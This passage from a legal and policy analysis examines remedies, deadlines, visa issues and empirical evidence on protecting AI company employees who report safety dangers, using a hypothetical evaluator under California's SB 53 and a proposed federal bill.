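Under California law, her lost salary and equity together come to $840,000. The federal bill would double her lost salary, which also comes to $840,000, so it would give her more for lost pay than California law only if she could recover something for the equity too. A California jury could also add punitive damages.

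These figures assume that she earns nothing for 18 months. If she instead spends the last six months at a nonprofit that pays her $75,000 for that period, her lost salary falls to $345,000. The bill doubles the back pay "otherwise owed", which suggests that a court would subtract her earnings before doubling. Her doubled back pay would then be $690,000, and each dollar she earned would reduce it by two dollars.

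### Unvested equity

Half of her pay is equity, which is fairly typical. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. They want the bill to state that back pay includes equity, because there is little case law on the question and courts have described lost equity as speculative.

*Shah v. Skillz Inc* (2024), a California Court of Appeal case, concerned Gautam Shah, who joined the private mobile gaming company Skillz in 2015. He accepted less cash in exchange for stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. In January 2018 he asked for a promotion and more pay. An executive then had the company search his email and learned that he had forwarded a confidential business report to his personal account. Skillz dismissed him that day without asking for his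 explanation and cancelled his vested options. Shah said he had wanted to read the report at home on his iPad.

A jury found that Skillz had used the report as a pretext and awarded Shah more than $11.5 million for breach of contract. The trial judge reduced the award, and the appeal court set it at $6,694,000. An expert for Skillz valued the options at $41,032 on the day of the dismissal. The court instead used the share price after Skillz went public, because Shah had no real market for the shares before then. It reasoned that a private company could otherwise take employees' options at almost no cost.

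However, Shah lost his tort claims, which depended on treating the options as wages. The court held that an option is a contractual right to buy shares, not an "amount" of money as California's definition of wages requires. He therefore could not seek punitive damages or legal fees.

*Shah* is less of an obstacle for safety staff than it might appear. Shah alleged that Skillz had retaliated against him for claiming his options, so his claim depended on the options being wages. An evaluator dismissed for reporting a danger would rely on a different public policy, and could claim the equity as a loss caused by the dismissal. California's definition of wages also does not determine what "back pay" means in a federal statute.

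The case also does not solve the evaluator's main problem, because Shah sued for options that had already vested, whereas the evaluator would be claiming equity that had not. The company could argue that it never owed her this equity and might lawfully have dismissed her before it vested. She would answer that damages should put her where she would have been if the company had obeyed the law, and that she would probably have stayed for those 18 months. Her argument seems stronger for equity due within that period than for equity due three years later.

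The type of equity may matter too. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court treated restricted stock (shares that an employee holds but cannot yet sell) as wages. The court in *Shah* distinguished restricted stock from options because the stock has a value that can be determined. OpenAI has used restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later and do not clearly belong to either category.

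Even if Congress adopted the wording that Gitau and colleagues propose, courts would have to choose a date on which to value the equity. If the company's shares tripled in price before judgment, the evaluator's $420,000 of equity would be worth $1,260,000, and doubling it would give her $2,520,000. A judge might think that excessive and use an earlier price. Congress could avoid the dispute by specifying the date.

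### Penalties and deterrence

The $10,000 penalty under section 1102.5 goes to the employee, according to the text on FindLaw. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, SB 53's threshold for large developers, takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes.

LawAI contrasts the $10,000 penalty for violating section 1102.5 with the maximum of $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. An employee who reports a catastrophic risk that breaks no law may be in a worse position, because section 1107.1 has no penalty of its own.

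The damages matter more to a company than the penalty, but an award of $1,680,000 would be only about a third of one per cent of revenue for a developer at the threshold. Gitau and colleagues propose a federal civil penalty of up to 1 per cent of an organisation's worldwide revenue per violation, which would be a maximum of $5 million for that developer. Tying the maximum to revenue makes sense when companies differ so much in size, but it would expose a large employer to a very large penalty for a minor reprisal, so the Labor Department would need guidance on how to set the amount.

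They would also make wilful retaliation a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the victim had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Most safety objectors would have disclosed such a danger, so the five-year maximum would usually apply in AI cases. A maximum that long is hard to justify for a manager who gives an employee a bad rating or a demotion. Their civil penalty targets the company, which has the most to gain from silencing an objector.

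### Temporary injunctions and reinstatement

Judges are usually reluctant to order an employer to keep someone on while a case is pending, because money can later make up for lost wages. Section 1107.1(h), as reproduced by FindLaw, makes such orders easier to obtain. A covered employee who has started a lawsuit or an administrative proceeding can ask a county's superior court for a temporary injunction. The court "shall" issue appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company violated the section. The subdivision also lets the court order what it considers "just and proper", so the judge probably has more freedom over the terms of the order than over whether to issue one.

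The judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees as well as the harm to the dismissed employee. Her lawyer could offer statements from colleagues who have stopped raising concerns, or records showing that reports to the company's anonymous channel fell after she left. Compensation paid to her two years later does little to undo her colleagues' reluctance to speak up in the meantime.

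An injunction can last until a court or the Labor Commissioner decides the case, and the company cannot suspend it by appealing. But the company can still discipline or dismiss the employee for conduct unrelated to her retaliation claim. The evaluator's employer would say that her disclosure to the outside group was unrelated conduct, and the judge would have to take a preliminary view of the company's motives. Because the section covers only her employment, it does not give the judge a basis for halting the model's release.

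LawAI notes that employees who report violations under section 1102.5 can seek similar injunctions.

Returning to the old job is often impractical, with or without an injunction. A large factory can move a reinstated worker to another shift under a different supervisor, but an AI evaluation team may have only eight people and one manager. A reinstated evaluator would need that manager to give her access to unreleased models and act on her results. After 18 months away, she might find that the company had replaced the models she knew and the tests she built. The company could also formally comply with a reinstatement order while giving her trivial work. She might already have a better job elsewhere.

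OSHA treats reinstatement as the normal remedy, but federal practice allows two substitutes. Courts have approved front pay, which compensates for future lost earnings, where the two sides are too hostile to work together. OSHA can also order "economic reinstatement", borrowed from mining law, in which the employer resumes the employee's pay and benefits but she does not return to work. Neither side has a right to choose it. Economic reinstatement would protect the evaluator's income and perhaps let her equity keep vesting, but the company would still have removed her from the team.

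The federal bill already allows an employee to be reinstated before winning the case. It adopts the Labor Department's procedures, under which OSHA can order preliminary reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause, and the order takes effect even if the employer asks for a hearing. Gitau and colleagues, who want to add injunctions to the bill, understate this protection when they describe the bill as offering relief only after an employee has won. But courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce OSHA's preliminary orders, and the employee has to wait for OSHA to investigate, so a right to go straight to a judge would still be an improvement.

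### Employees on visas

Many employees at AI companies hold temporary visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship, most commonly the H-1B. When the job ends, an H-1B employee generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Under the federal bill, she could not go to court until 180 days after complaining to the Labor Department. By then she and her family might have been abroad for four months, and she might have abandoned her application for permanent residence. The employer could not lawfully rehire her until she again had permission to work.

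A temporary injunction under section 1107.1(h) might help, because a judge could order the company to restore her employment within weeks. But the immigration authorities would decide whether that preserved her status.

Under a law passed by Congress, an H-1B employee who suffers retaliation for reporting breaches of the visa programme's rules may be allowed to stay in the United States and look for other work. This protection does not cover an employee who reports that a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen.

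Gitau and colleagues would extend the idea to AI whistleblowers, using language from the POWER Act, an earlier proposal that Congress did not pass. Withdrawing or declining to renew a visa petition because of a protected report would count as retaliation. An employee with credible, documented evidence that retaliation had put her immigration status at risk would receive permission to work and protection from deportation for up to two years, and could renew both while her complaint was pending.

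The temporary status is the more valuable half of this proposal. An employer must tell the immigration authorities when an H-1B employee leaves, so a dismissed employee usually loses her visa even if the employer takes no further action against her. Some people might file weak complaints to stay in the country, but the documents would have to show both the protected report and what the employer did afterwards, which should exclude most invented claims. The politics may be a bigger difficulty, since adding immigration to a bipartisan bill could lose votes.

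### Deadlines

Missing a deadline can end even a very strong claim. The shortest limits apply to federal complaints.

| Claim | Where it starts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy tort | California court | 2 years |
| Section 1102.5, damages | California court | 3 years |
| Section 1102.5, penalty | California court | 1 year |
| Section 1102.5, complaint | Labor Commissioner | 1 year |
| SB 53, section 1107.1 | California court | Not stated, probably 3 years |
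| Sarbanes-Oxley | Labor Department | 180 days |
| National Labor Relations Act | Labor Relations Board | 6 months |
| Federal AI bill | Labor Department | 90 days |

Summaries of the federal bill often give a much longer period, which is misleading. Gitau and colleagues, for example, describe it as six years from the retaliation or three years from the discovery of the relevant facts, whichever is later, with a maximum of ten years.

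The more serious problem is that those limits apply only to lawsuits, and an employee cannot sue until she has complained to the Labor Department and waited 180 days without a final decision. The bill applies the procedures in section 42121(b) of title 49 to her complaint, and that section requires her to file "not later than 90 days" after the violation (U.S. Code, 2023). The Anti-Money Laundering Act refers to the same section in almost the same words, and OSHA interprets that Act as adopting the 90-day limit. An employee who waits a year to complain has therefore probably lost her federal claim.

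The six-year limit makes more sense under Dodd-Frank, which has the same time limits (quoted in Berger Montague, 2018), because a Dodd-Frank whistleblower can sue without first complaining to the Labor Department. Under the AI bill, the longer limits would matter mainly to someone who had complained to the department on time and was still waiting for its decision.

Under the bill, an employee may not sue more than six years after the violation "or" more than three years after she knew, or should have known, the material facts. The bill does not add "whichever is later", and law firms disagree about the identical wording in Dodd-Frank. Seyfarth treats each period as a separate bar, so a claim must meet both deadlines. DiCello Levitt presents them as alternatives, which would let an employee use the longer one.

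Seyfarth's reading fits the sentence better, because a rule that someone may not do one thing or another normally forbids both. The False Claims Act, a law on fraud against the government, has similar periods but expressly adds "whichever occurs last", so Congress evidently knows how to choose the later date. The best counterargument is that the bill also sets a ten-year maximum, which would serve no purpose if every claim expired after six years. That is a drafting flaw, but probably not enough to override the plain prohibition.

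The law is therefore best read as requiring an employee to complain to the Labor Department within 90 days. If she later sues, she should do so within three years of learning the facts, which for most dismissed employees means three years from the day they were told of their dismissal.

The 90-day period for filing a complaint with OSHA starts when the employer communicates its decision, not on the employee's last day at work. If managers tell an employee on March 1 that her job will end on April 30, she must complain by May 30, a month after she leaves. An internal appeal does not ordinarily pause this period. OSHA may extend it if she mistakenly complains to the wrong agency within the 90 days, but courts allow this only in limited circumstances. OSHA accepts complaints orally or in writing, in any language.

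### The evaluator's timetable

The evaluator in San Francisco should seek an injunction first. Her chances of returning to her job fall as the team replaces her, and if she holds an H-1B visa, she has about 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. She has longer to sue for damages, but should sue within a year if she also wants the $10,000 penalty. If the federal bill were law, she would have to complain to the Labor Department within 90 days of hearing about her dismissal, even if her California lawsuit was already under way.

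In the variant about teenage users, she would recover nothing for her memo under California's whistleblower laws or the tort. If she won under the federal bill, she could recover $840,000 in doubled salary, the same as in the main case. She could therefore lose her only claim by missing the 90-day deadline.

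## Whether legal protection leads people to report, and at what cost

Whistleblower statutes compensate employees after a company has punished them, but legislators pass them mainly to make other employees willing to speak. The argument for doing so rests on four claims:

- safety staff learn of a danger before people outside the company do
- fear of dismissal keeps some of them silent
- legal protection reduces that fear
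- someone who can act on the warning receives it

If any of these is false, a statute may still compensate a dismissed evaluator, but it will do little to prevent a dangerous release. Most of the evidence concerns corporate fraud, which leaves records and is often discovered eventually. An evaluator usually warns of harm that has not happened and may never happen, so the fraud studies only partly apply to her.

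### Who finds out first

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to work out who had exposed it. The companies' own managers or directors revealed 64 of the alleged frauds. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the other 152, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent.

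Dyck and colleagues' explanation is that employees come across fraud in their normal work, while outsiders have to look for it. They also think that several employees know about almost any fraud. If so, 17 per cent is a low figure, because in most cases everyone who knew either kept quiet or told only people inside the company. The study credits whoever first brought a fraud to light. For Enron, that was the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. The study also misses any employee who persuaded managers to stop a fraud before it became a scandal. Most safety staff who write a memo hope to persuade managers in the same way, before a problem becomes a scandal.

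Safety staff have an even greater advantage over outsiders before a release, because hardly anyone else can test the model. Their advantage shrinks after release, because a public chatbot, unlike a company's accounts, is open to independent researchers to examine. It remains large for models that a company uses only internally.

However, employees may be unsure whether what they have seen is dangerous. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode with AIWI's founder, *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, describes a survey of staff at frontier developers in which roughly half of respondents lacked confidence in their ability to judge whether something they had observed was a serious cause for concern. An evaluator whose model scores slightly above a limit on a new test will often be less sure of what she has found than an accountant who finds a forged invoice, and a right to report does not help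 her judge whether the score matters. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes an official advice service for employees who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a company has broken the rules.

### Fear and silence

Surveys of the general workforce find that fear explains much of the silence about wrongdoing, though not most of it. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, summarises a 2011 survey in which 45 per cent of American workers had observed wrongdoing, and 65 per cent of those witnesses had reported it. Of the witnesses who did not report, 46 per cent cited fear of retaliation. About 16 per cent of all witnesses therefore kept quiet at least partly out of fear, and slightly more kept quiet without citing fear.

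In a newer survey of more than 1,000 Americans, a third said fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting misconduct (Outten & Golden, *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point*, 2026). The law firm that commissioned the survey represents whistleblowers, and people do not always predict their own behavior accurately.

The most striking figures on AI come from weaker evidence. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. But the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so a worker who let a colleague's exaggerated sales claim pass would count towards the 82 per cent, as would one who concealed a dangerous test result.

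Among the reasons respondents gave, fear of being blacklisted in the industry came up in 42 per cent of answers, and fear of losing equity in 40 per cent. A law against retaliation protects poorly against blacklisting, because an employee can seldom prove why another company did not hire her. One insider whom AIWI interviewed expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination," according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. Another was uncomfortable even asking how the company's procedures worked.

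Some staff stay silent for reasons other than fear of punishment. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research finding that people are more likely to be dishonest as a group when they share a reward, and suggests that a release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. An evaluator who receives half her pay in equity may lose money by delaying a launch, even if her managers thank her for it. Others may think that objecting is pointless. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports on interviews with engineers in technology, finance and other industries, many of whom recognised ethical risks in their systems but lacked the authority, incentives and support to act on them.

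Estimates of how realistic the fear is vary with whose experience researchers count. In the 2011 survey, 22 per cent of those who reported wrongdoing said they had suffered retaliation. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers and found retaliation in 57 to 67 per cent of them, a range that allows for missing information. Reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent. In the fraud study, 82 per cent of the employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names (about 14 of 17) said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

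The higher figures come from people whose disclosures became famous or cost a company millions of dollars. An evaluator whose managers accept her critical report is more like the survey's respondents. If her report threatens a flagship release, she is more like the famous whistleblowers, so she has the most reason to be afraid when her warning is most important.

### Whether protection changes behaviour

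The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is the best natural test of whether legal protection leads employees to report. Dyck and colleagues found that the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18 to 13 per cent after the Act. That share should have risen if the Act had made employees much more willing to speak.

This result is weaker than it looks, partly because the same reforms made auditors more vigilant, and the auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent. Employees' share could therefore have fallen even if they reported as often as before. The study also covered only about two years after the Act, and employees exposed only 26 frauds in the whole study period. The study neither shows that protection fails nor supports the idea that protection alone makes a large difference.

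Dyck and colleagues suggest several reasons the effect might be small. A law can protect an employee's current job but not her chances of promotion, and it doesn't help if the company goes bankrupt. It also does not prevent ostracism. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed fraud at Xerox, said that "he'll never get a job in Corporate America again." Most large AI developers are in no danger of bankruptcy, but ostracism could be worse in an industry with so few employers.

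Employees must also know that the protection exists. More than 40 per cent of respondents to the Outten & Golden survey had not heard of government whistleblower programmes. According to The Cognitive Revolution, most of the staff AIWI surveyed at frontier developers did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, though the episode gives no sample size. AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six developers. It includes questions that only an insider could answer, to screen out impostors. SB 53 requires companies to notify covered employees of their rights, which is an inexpensive way to address this lack of awareness.

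For *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed four agencies and six organisations with experience of whistleblowing. Most of the specialists in those organisations said that even unenforceable confidentiality agreements can discourage reports. Some also cited the cost of a lawyer. Others said that employers can detect a disclosure by monitoring staff communications, and one had seen a company put someone known for retaliation in charge of its reporting channel. These specialists see many cases, but the interviews did not measure how often each problem occurs.

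Employees cannot easily tell from the record how earlier complainants fared. In fiscal years 2018 to 2023, OSHA recorded 4,773 outcomes in favour of employees under the more than 20 whistleblower laws it enforces. In only 203 of these, about 4 per cent, did OSHA find reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated. The rest were settlements. The figures leave out complaints that failed, so an employee cannot use them to estimate the chance of success. Settlements can pay well, but they rarely give colleagues a public finding that the company did wrong.

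Protection may work better by changing how managers act. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, responded to the federal AI bill by urging companies to train supervisors to handle reports about AI neutrally and document them, whether or not the bill passed. If the law leads a manager to consult a lawyer before dismissing an evaluator, it has helped the evaluator even if she has never heard of it. This effect is hard to measure because it consists of dismissals that do not happen.

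Some evidence suggests that reports change companies. General Counsel News' *Whistle-Blowers Spur Companies to Change Their Ways* describes a University of Iowa study in which financial wrongdoing fell for at least two years at companies that had faced a whistleblower investigation. AIWI reviewed six AI cases in which the whistleblower's name is public. In all six, the whistleblower tried internal channels before going outside, and the company made some change. But cases that become public are probably the ones that had an effect, and a change such as a new ethics unit does not necessarily make a model safer.

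### Who can act on a warning

In at least 40 per cent of Beri and Baker's 30 cases, the whistleblower had to overcome a lack of trust that anyone would act, and in at least 43 per cent, a fear of retaliation. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually reported to someone outside it.

This doubt is reasonable for a warning that alleges no breach of law because, as LawAI notes, no state or federal authority clearly has the power to act on it. The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary some power, but Congress has not passed it. For now, staff on the Attorney General's hotline, who refer calls to the appropriate authority, may have nowhere to send a warning about a lawful release.

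The Attorney General has strong powers once a company breaks the law, but the state's suit against OpenAI came four months after the attack on Hugging Face. To stop a release in advance, the state would have to persuade a judge within days that serious harm was likely.

A warning that describes only a danger can still lead investigators to a violation. If an evaluator's results contradict what her company has published about its risks, the Attorney General can investigate the company under SB 53 for a false statement. The evaluator can make this easier by attaching the published statement to her warning.

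Federal agencies differ in what they can do for people who contact them. The table shows which measures each of the four agencies told GAO it uses.

| Agency | Pays rewards | Investigates retaliation | Provides relief to the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Yes | Yes | – |
| Internal Revenue Service | Yes | – | – |
| OSHA | – | Yes | Yes |
| Federal Trade Commission | – | – | – |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no statutory power to protect people who report to it, and OSHA cannot take their complaints of retaliation. This gap matters most for AI because the FTC polices deceptive claims to consumers. FTC officials also told GAO that some people had refused to cooperate because of confidentiality agreements. Some agreements require employees to tell the company when law enforcement contacts them, which gives a company under investigation time to prepare its answers.

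The SEC has more power but can use it only where someone may have broken securities law. By November 2024 it had brought 32 cases against people or companies for obstructing reports and five for retaliation. It can fine a company for dismissing a whistleblower but cannot reverse the dismissal.

Agencies also need enough staff to find the important warnings. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024, Beri and Baker note, and critics say its team of 30 to 50 is far too small. More than 14,000 of that year's tips came from two people, according to GAO. An office for AI would hear from far fewer insiders, but it might receive thousands of messages from the public about strange conversations with chatbots.

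It would also need unusual expertise. An SEC investigator can compare an employee's account with invoices and bank records. An official checking a warning about a pathogen needs a biologist, access to the unreleased model and a way to establish what the model adds to published research. LawAI urges the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to obtain specialist help and work together. The Attorney General's office was hiring one AI expert in 2026, but one person is unlikely to be able to judge warnings about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

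Poor coordination between agencies can also hurt the employee. Tax confidentiality law prevents the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from confirming to the Labor Department that someone gave it information. An employee who says her company fired her for reporting tax fraud therefore cannot rely on the IRS to confirm that she made the report. A statute creating an AI office could avoid this problem by letting the office confirm that an employee made a report if she consents.

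When staff warn outsiders about a danger that breaks no law, the weakest of the four claims is that someone can act on the warning. That claim is much stronger for internal warnings, because managers can delay a release for any reason. This is a good argument for protecting internal memos at least as strongly as letters to officials.

### Costs and objections

Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, warns that under the federal bill companies could face complaints about allegedly biased algorithms, safeguards that an employee considers insufficient, or "other subjective concerns." Companies would also have to preserve internal reports, emails and chat messages about AI.

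A related fear is that poor performers will use these laws to keep their jobs. An evaluator who expects to be dismissed could write an alarming memo, and her employer might then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Some companies will pay a settlement to avoid that, even if her work was bad. The usual answer is that a company with honest records can defend the dismissal, and Fisher Phillips itself describes a fair and consistent personnel process as one of the best defences. That defence works better for a large developer with years of written reviews than for a start-up that has never reviewed anyone.

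The fraud research gives some reassurance about weak claims. Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller proportion of shareholder lawsuits were frivolous in healthcare, where whistleblowers can win large rewards, than in other industries. They counted a suit as frivolous if a court dismissed it or it settled for less than $3 million. But shareholders brought these suits, not dismissed employees, so the finding is only weak evidence of how often a poor performer will claim retaliation.

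Reporting also creates a risk of leaks, because every report puts sensitive material in another place. The statutes limit this risk by protecting only reports to managers and authorities, but a government file of test results on pathogens would still be an attractive target for hackers. Beri and Baker recommend strong computer security to protect whistleblowers' identities, and the same precautions would protect what they disclose. The office receiving a report could also ask for a short description first and then inspect the technical details at the company.

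Companies might also respond by letting fewer people see bad news. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that if a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond appropriately, evidence of this may help prove negligence in a later lawsuit. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to discourage written warnings, and a law that protects the people who write them strengthens that reason. The company could show dangerous results only to a few trusted managers or hire fewer evaluators. SB 53 limits this response for large developers by requiring them to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

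SB 53 covers employees who assess catastrophic risks but not contractors who do the same work, so a developer could also reduce its exposure by giving the tests to contractors. Covering both groups would remove that incentive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Governor Newsom convened, says that broader coverage may bring more accountability but costs more, since developers may need extra reporting channels for contractors and other third parties. For a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, that expense seems small beside the value of hearing from the people who test its models.

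Supporters of internal whistleblowing channels argue that employers benefit from them. One told Transformer that the channels stop small problems from becoming crises and make employees more satisfied and loyal. But when AIWI ran a campaign asking one AI company's employees whether they would support such channels, the company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

### Rewards for reporting

Legal protection is meant to return whistleblowers to the position they were in before they reported, while a reward can leave them better off. A reward can also make up for losses that no court will compensate, such as years of quiet blacklisting. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected when a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. By the end of the 2024 fiscal year, it had paid more than $2.2 billion.

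The evidence that rewards lead people to report is better than the evidence that protection alone does. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. Many of these cases arise in healthcare, where the government pays a large share of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in healthcare and 14 per cent in other industries. The difference remained after they controlled for how heavily an industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. Healthcare may still differ from other industries in ways they did not measure.

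Rewards also seem to deter fraud. Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work?* reports Philip Berger and Heemin Lee's finding that the SEC programme reduced the likelihood of corporate financial fraud by 12 to 22 per cent. It also cites a Bloomberg investigation that found the programme often ignored its own rules, kept much of its work secret and enriched law firms that had hired former agency officials.

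Some critics expect rewards to attract false tips. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little harm to compliance as long as they rarely succeed, though officials still have to read them. Another concern is that money might weaken the moral motives that at least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers they studied appeared to have. Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence on this as conflicting but, on balance, favour rewards for AI whistleblowers. If penalties are not large enough, they suggest paying whistleblowers a higher percentage of them than the SEC does, because AI staff may be giving up very lucrative careers.

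A reward of this kind suits warnings about AI poorly because it is a share of a penalty, and a company that has broken no law pays no penalty. An evaluator who persuades her managers to delay a release has done what the public would want but earns nothing, though she might have become rich by waiting until the company broke the law. Beri and Baker also note that auditors may not need such large incentives, since finding problems is already their job, and the same is true of evaluators.

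A fixed payment for information that reveals a serious danger, even if no one has broken the law, would avoid the incentive to wait. But someone would have to decide which dangers were serious, and that requires the expertise that authorities now lack. Until they have it, rewards are useful as a supplement for reports of false statements and other violations, but they can't replace protection for people who warn about lawful risks.

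### The evaluator's choice

In Beri and Baker's cases, continuing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, so a whistleblower who took months to find a lawyer and an interested official could still stop it. The evaluator cannot take that long, because the release is nine days away. Of her four acts, only the memo reaches someone who could easily postpone the release in time, and the law protects the memo well.

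Her letter to the Attorney General is more useful if she alleges that the company is about to breach its own safety framework, because the state can enforce SB 53. Even then, officials probably wouldn't find a biologist to assess her claim before the release.

A reward would not make her much more likely to report. The maximum penalty for a breach of SB 53 is $1 million, so if California paid whistleblowers 30 per cent of the penalty, she would receive at most $300,000, a little over six months' pay. That is poor compensation if she fears that no other developer will hire her.

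In the variant about teenage users, the FTC would be the natural agency to approach if the company had made false claims to parents. Section 1102.5 would protect her report, but she would have no federal protection. If the company had made no false claims, there would be no penalty to fund a reward for her.
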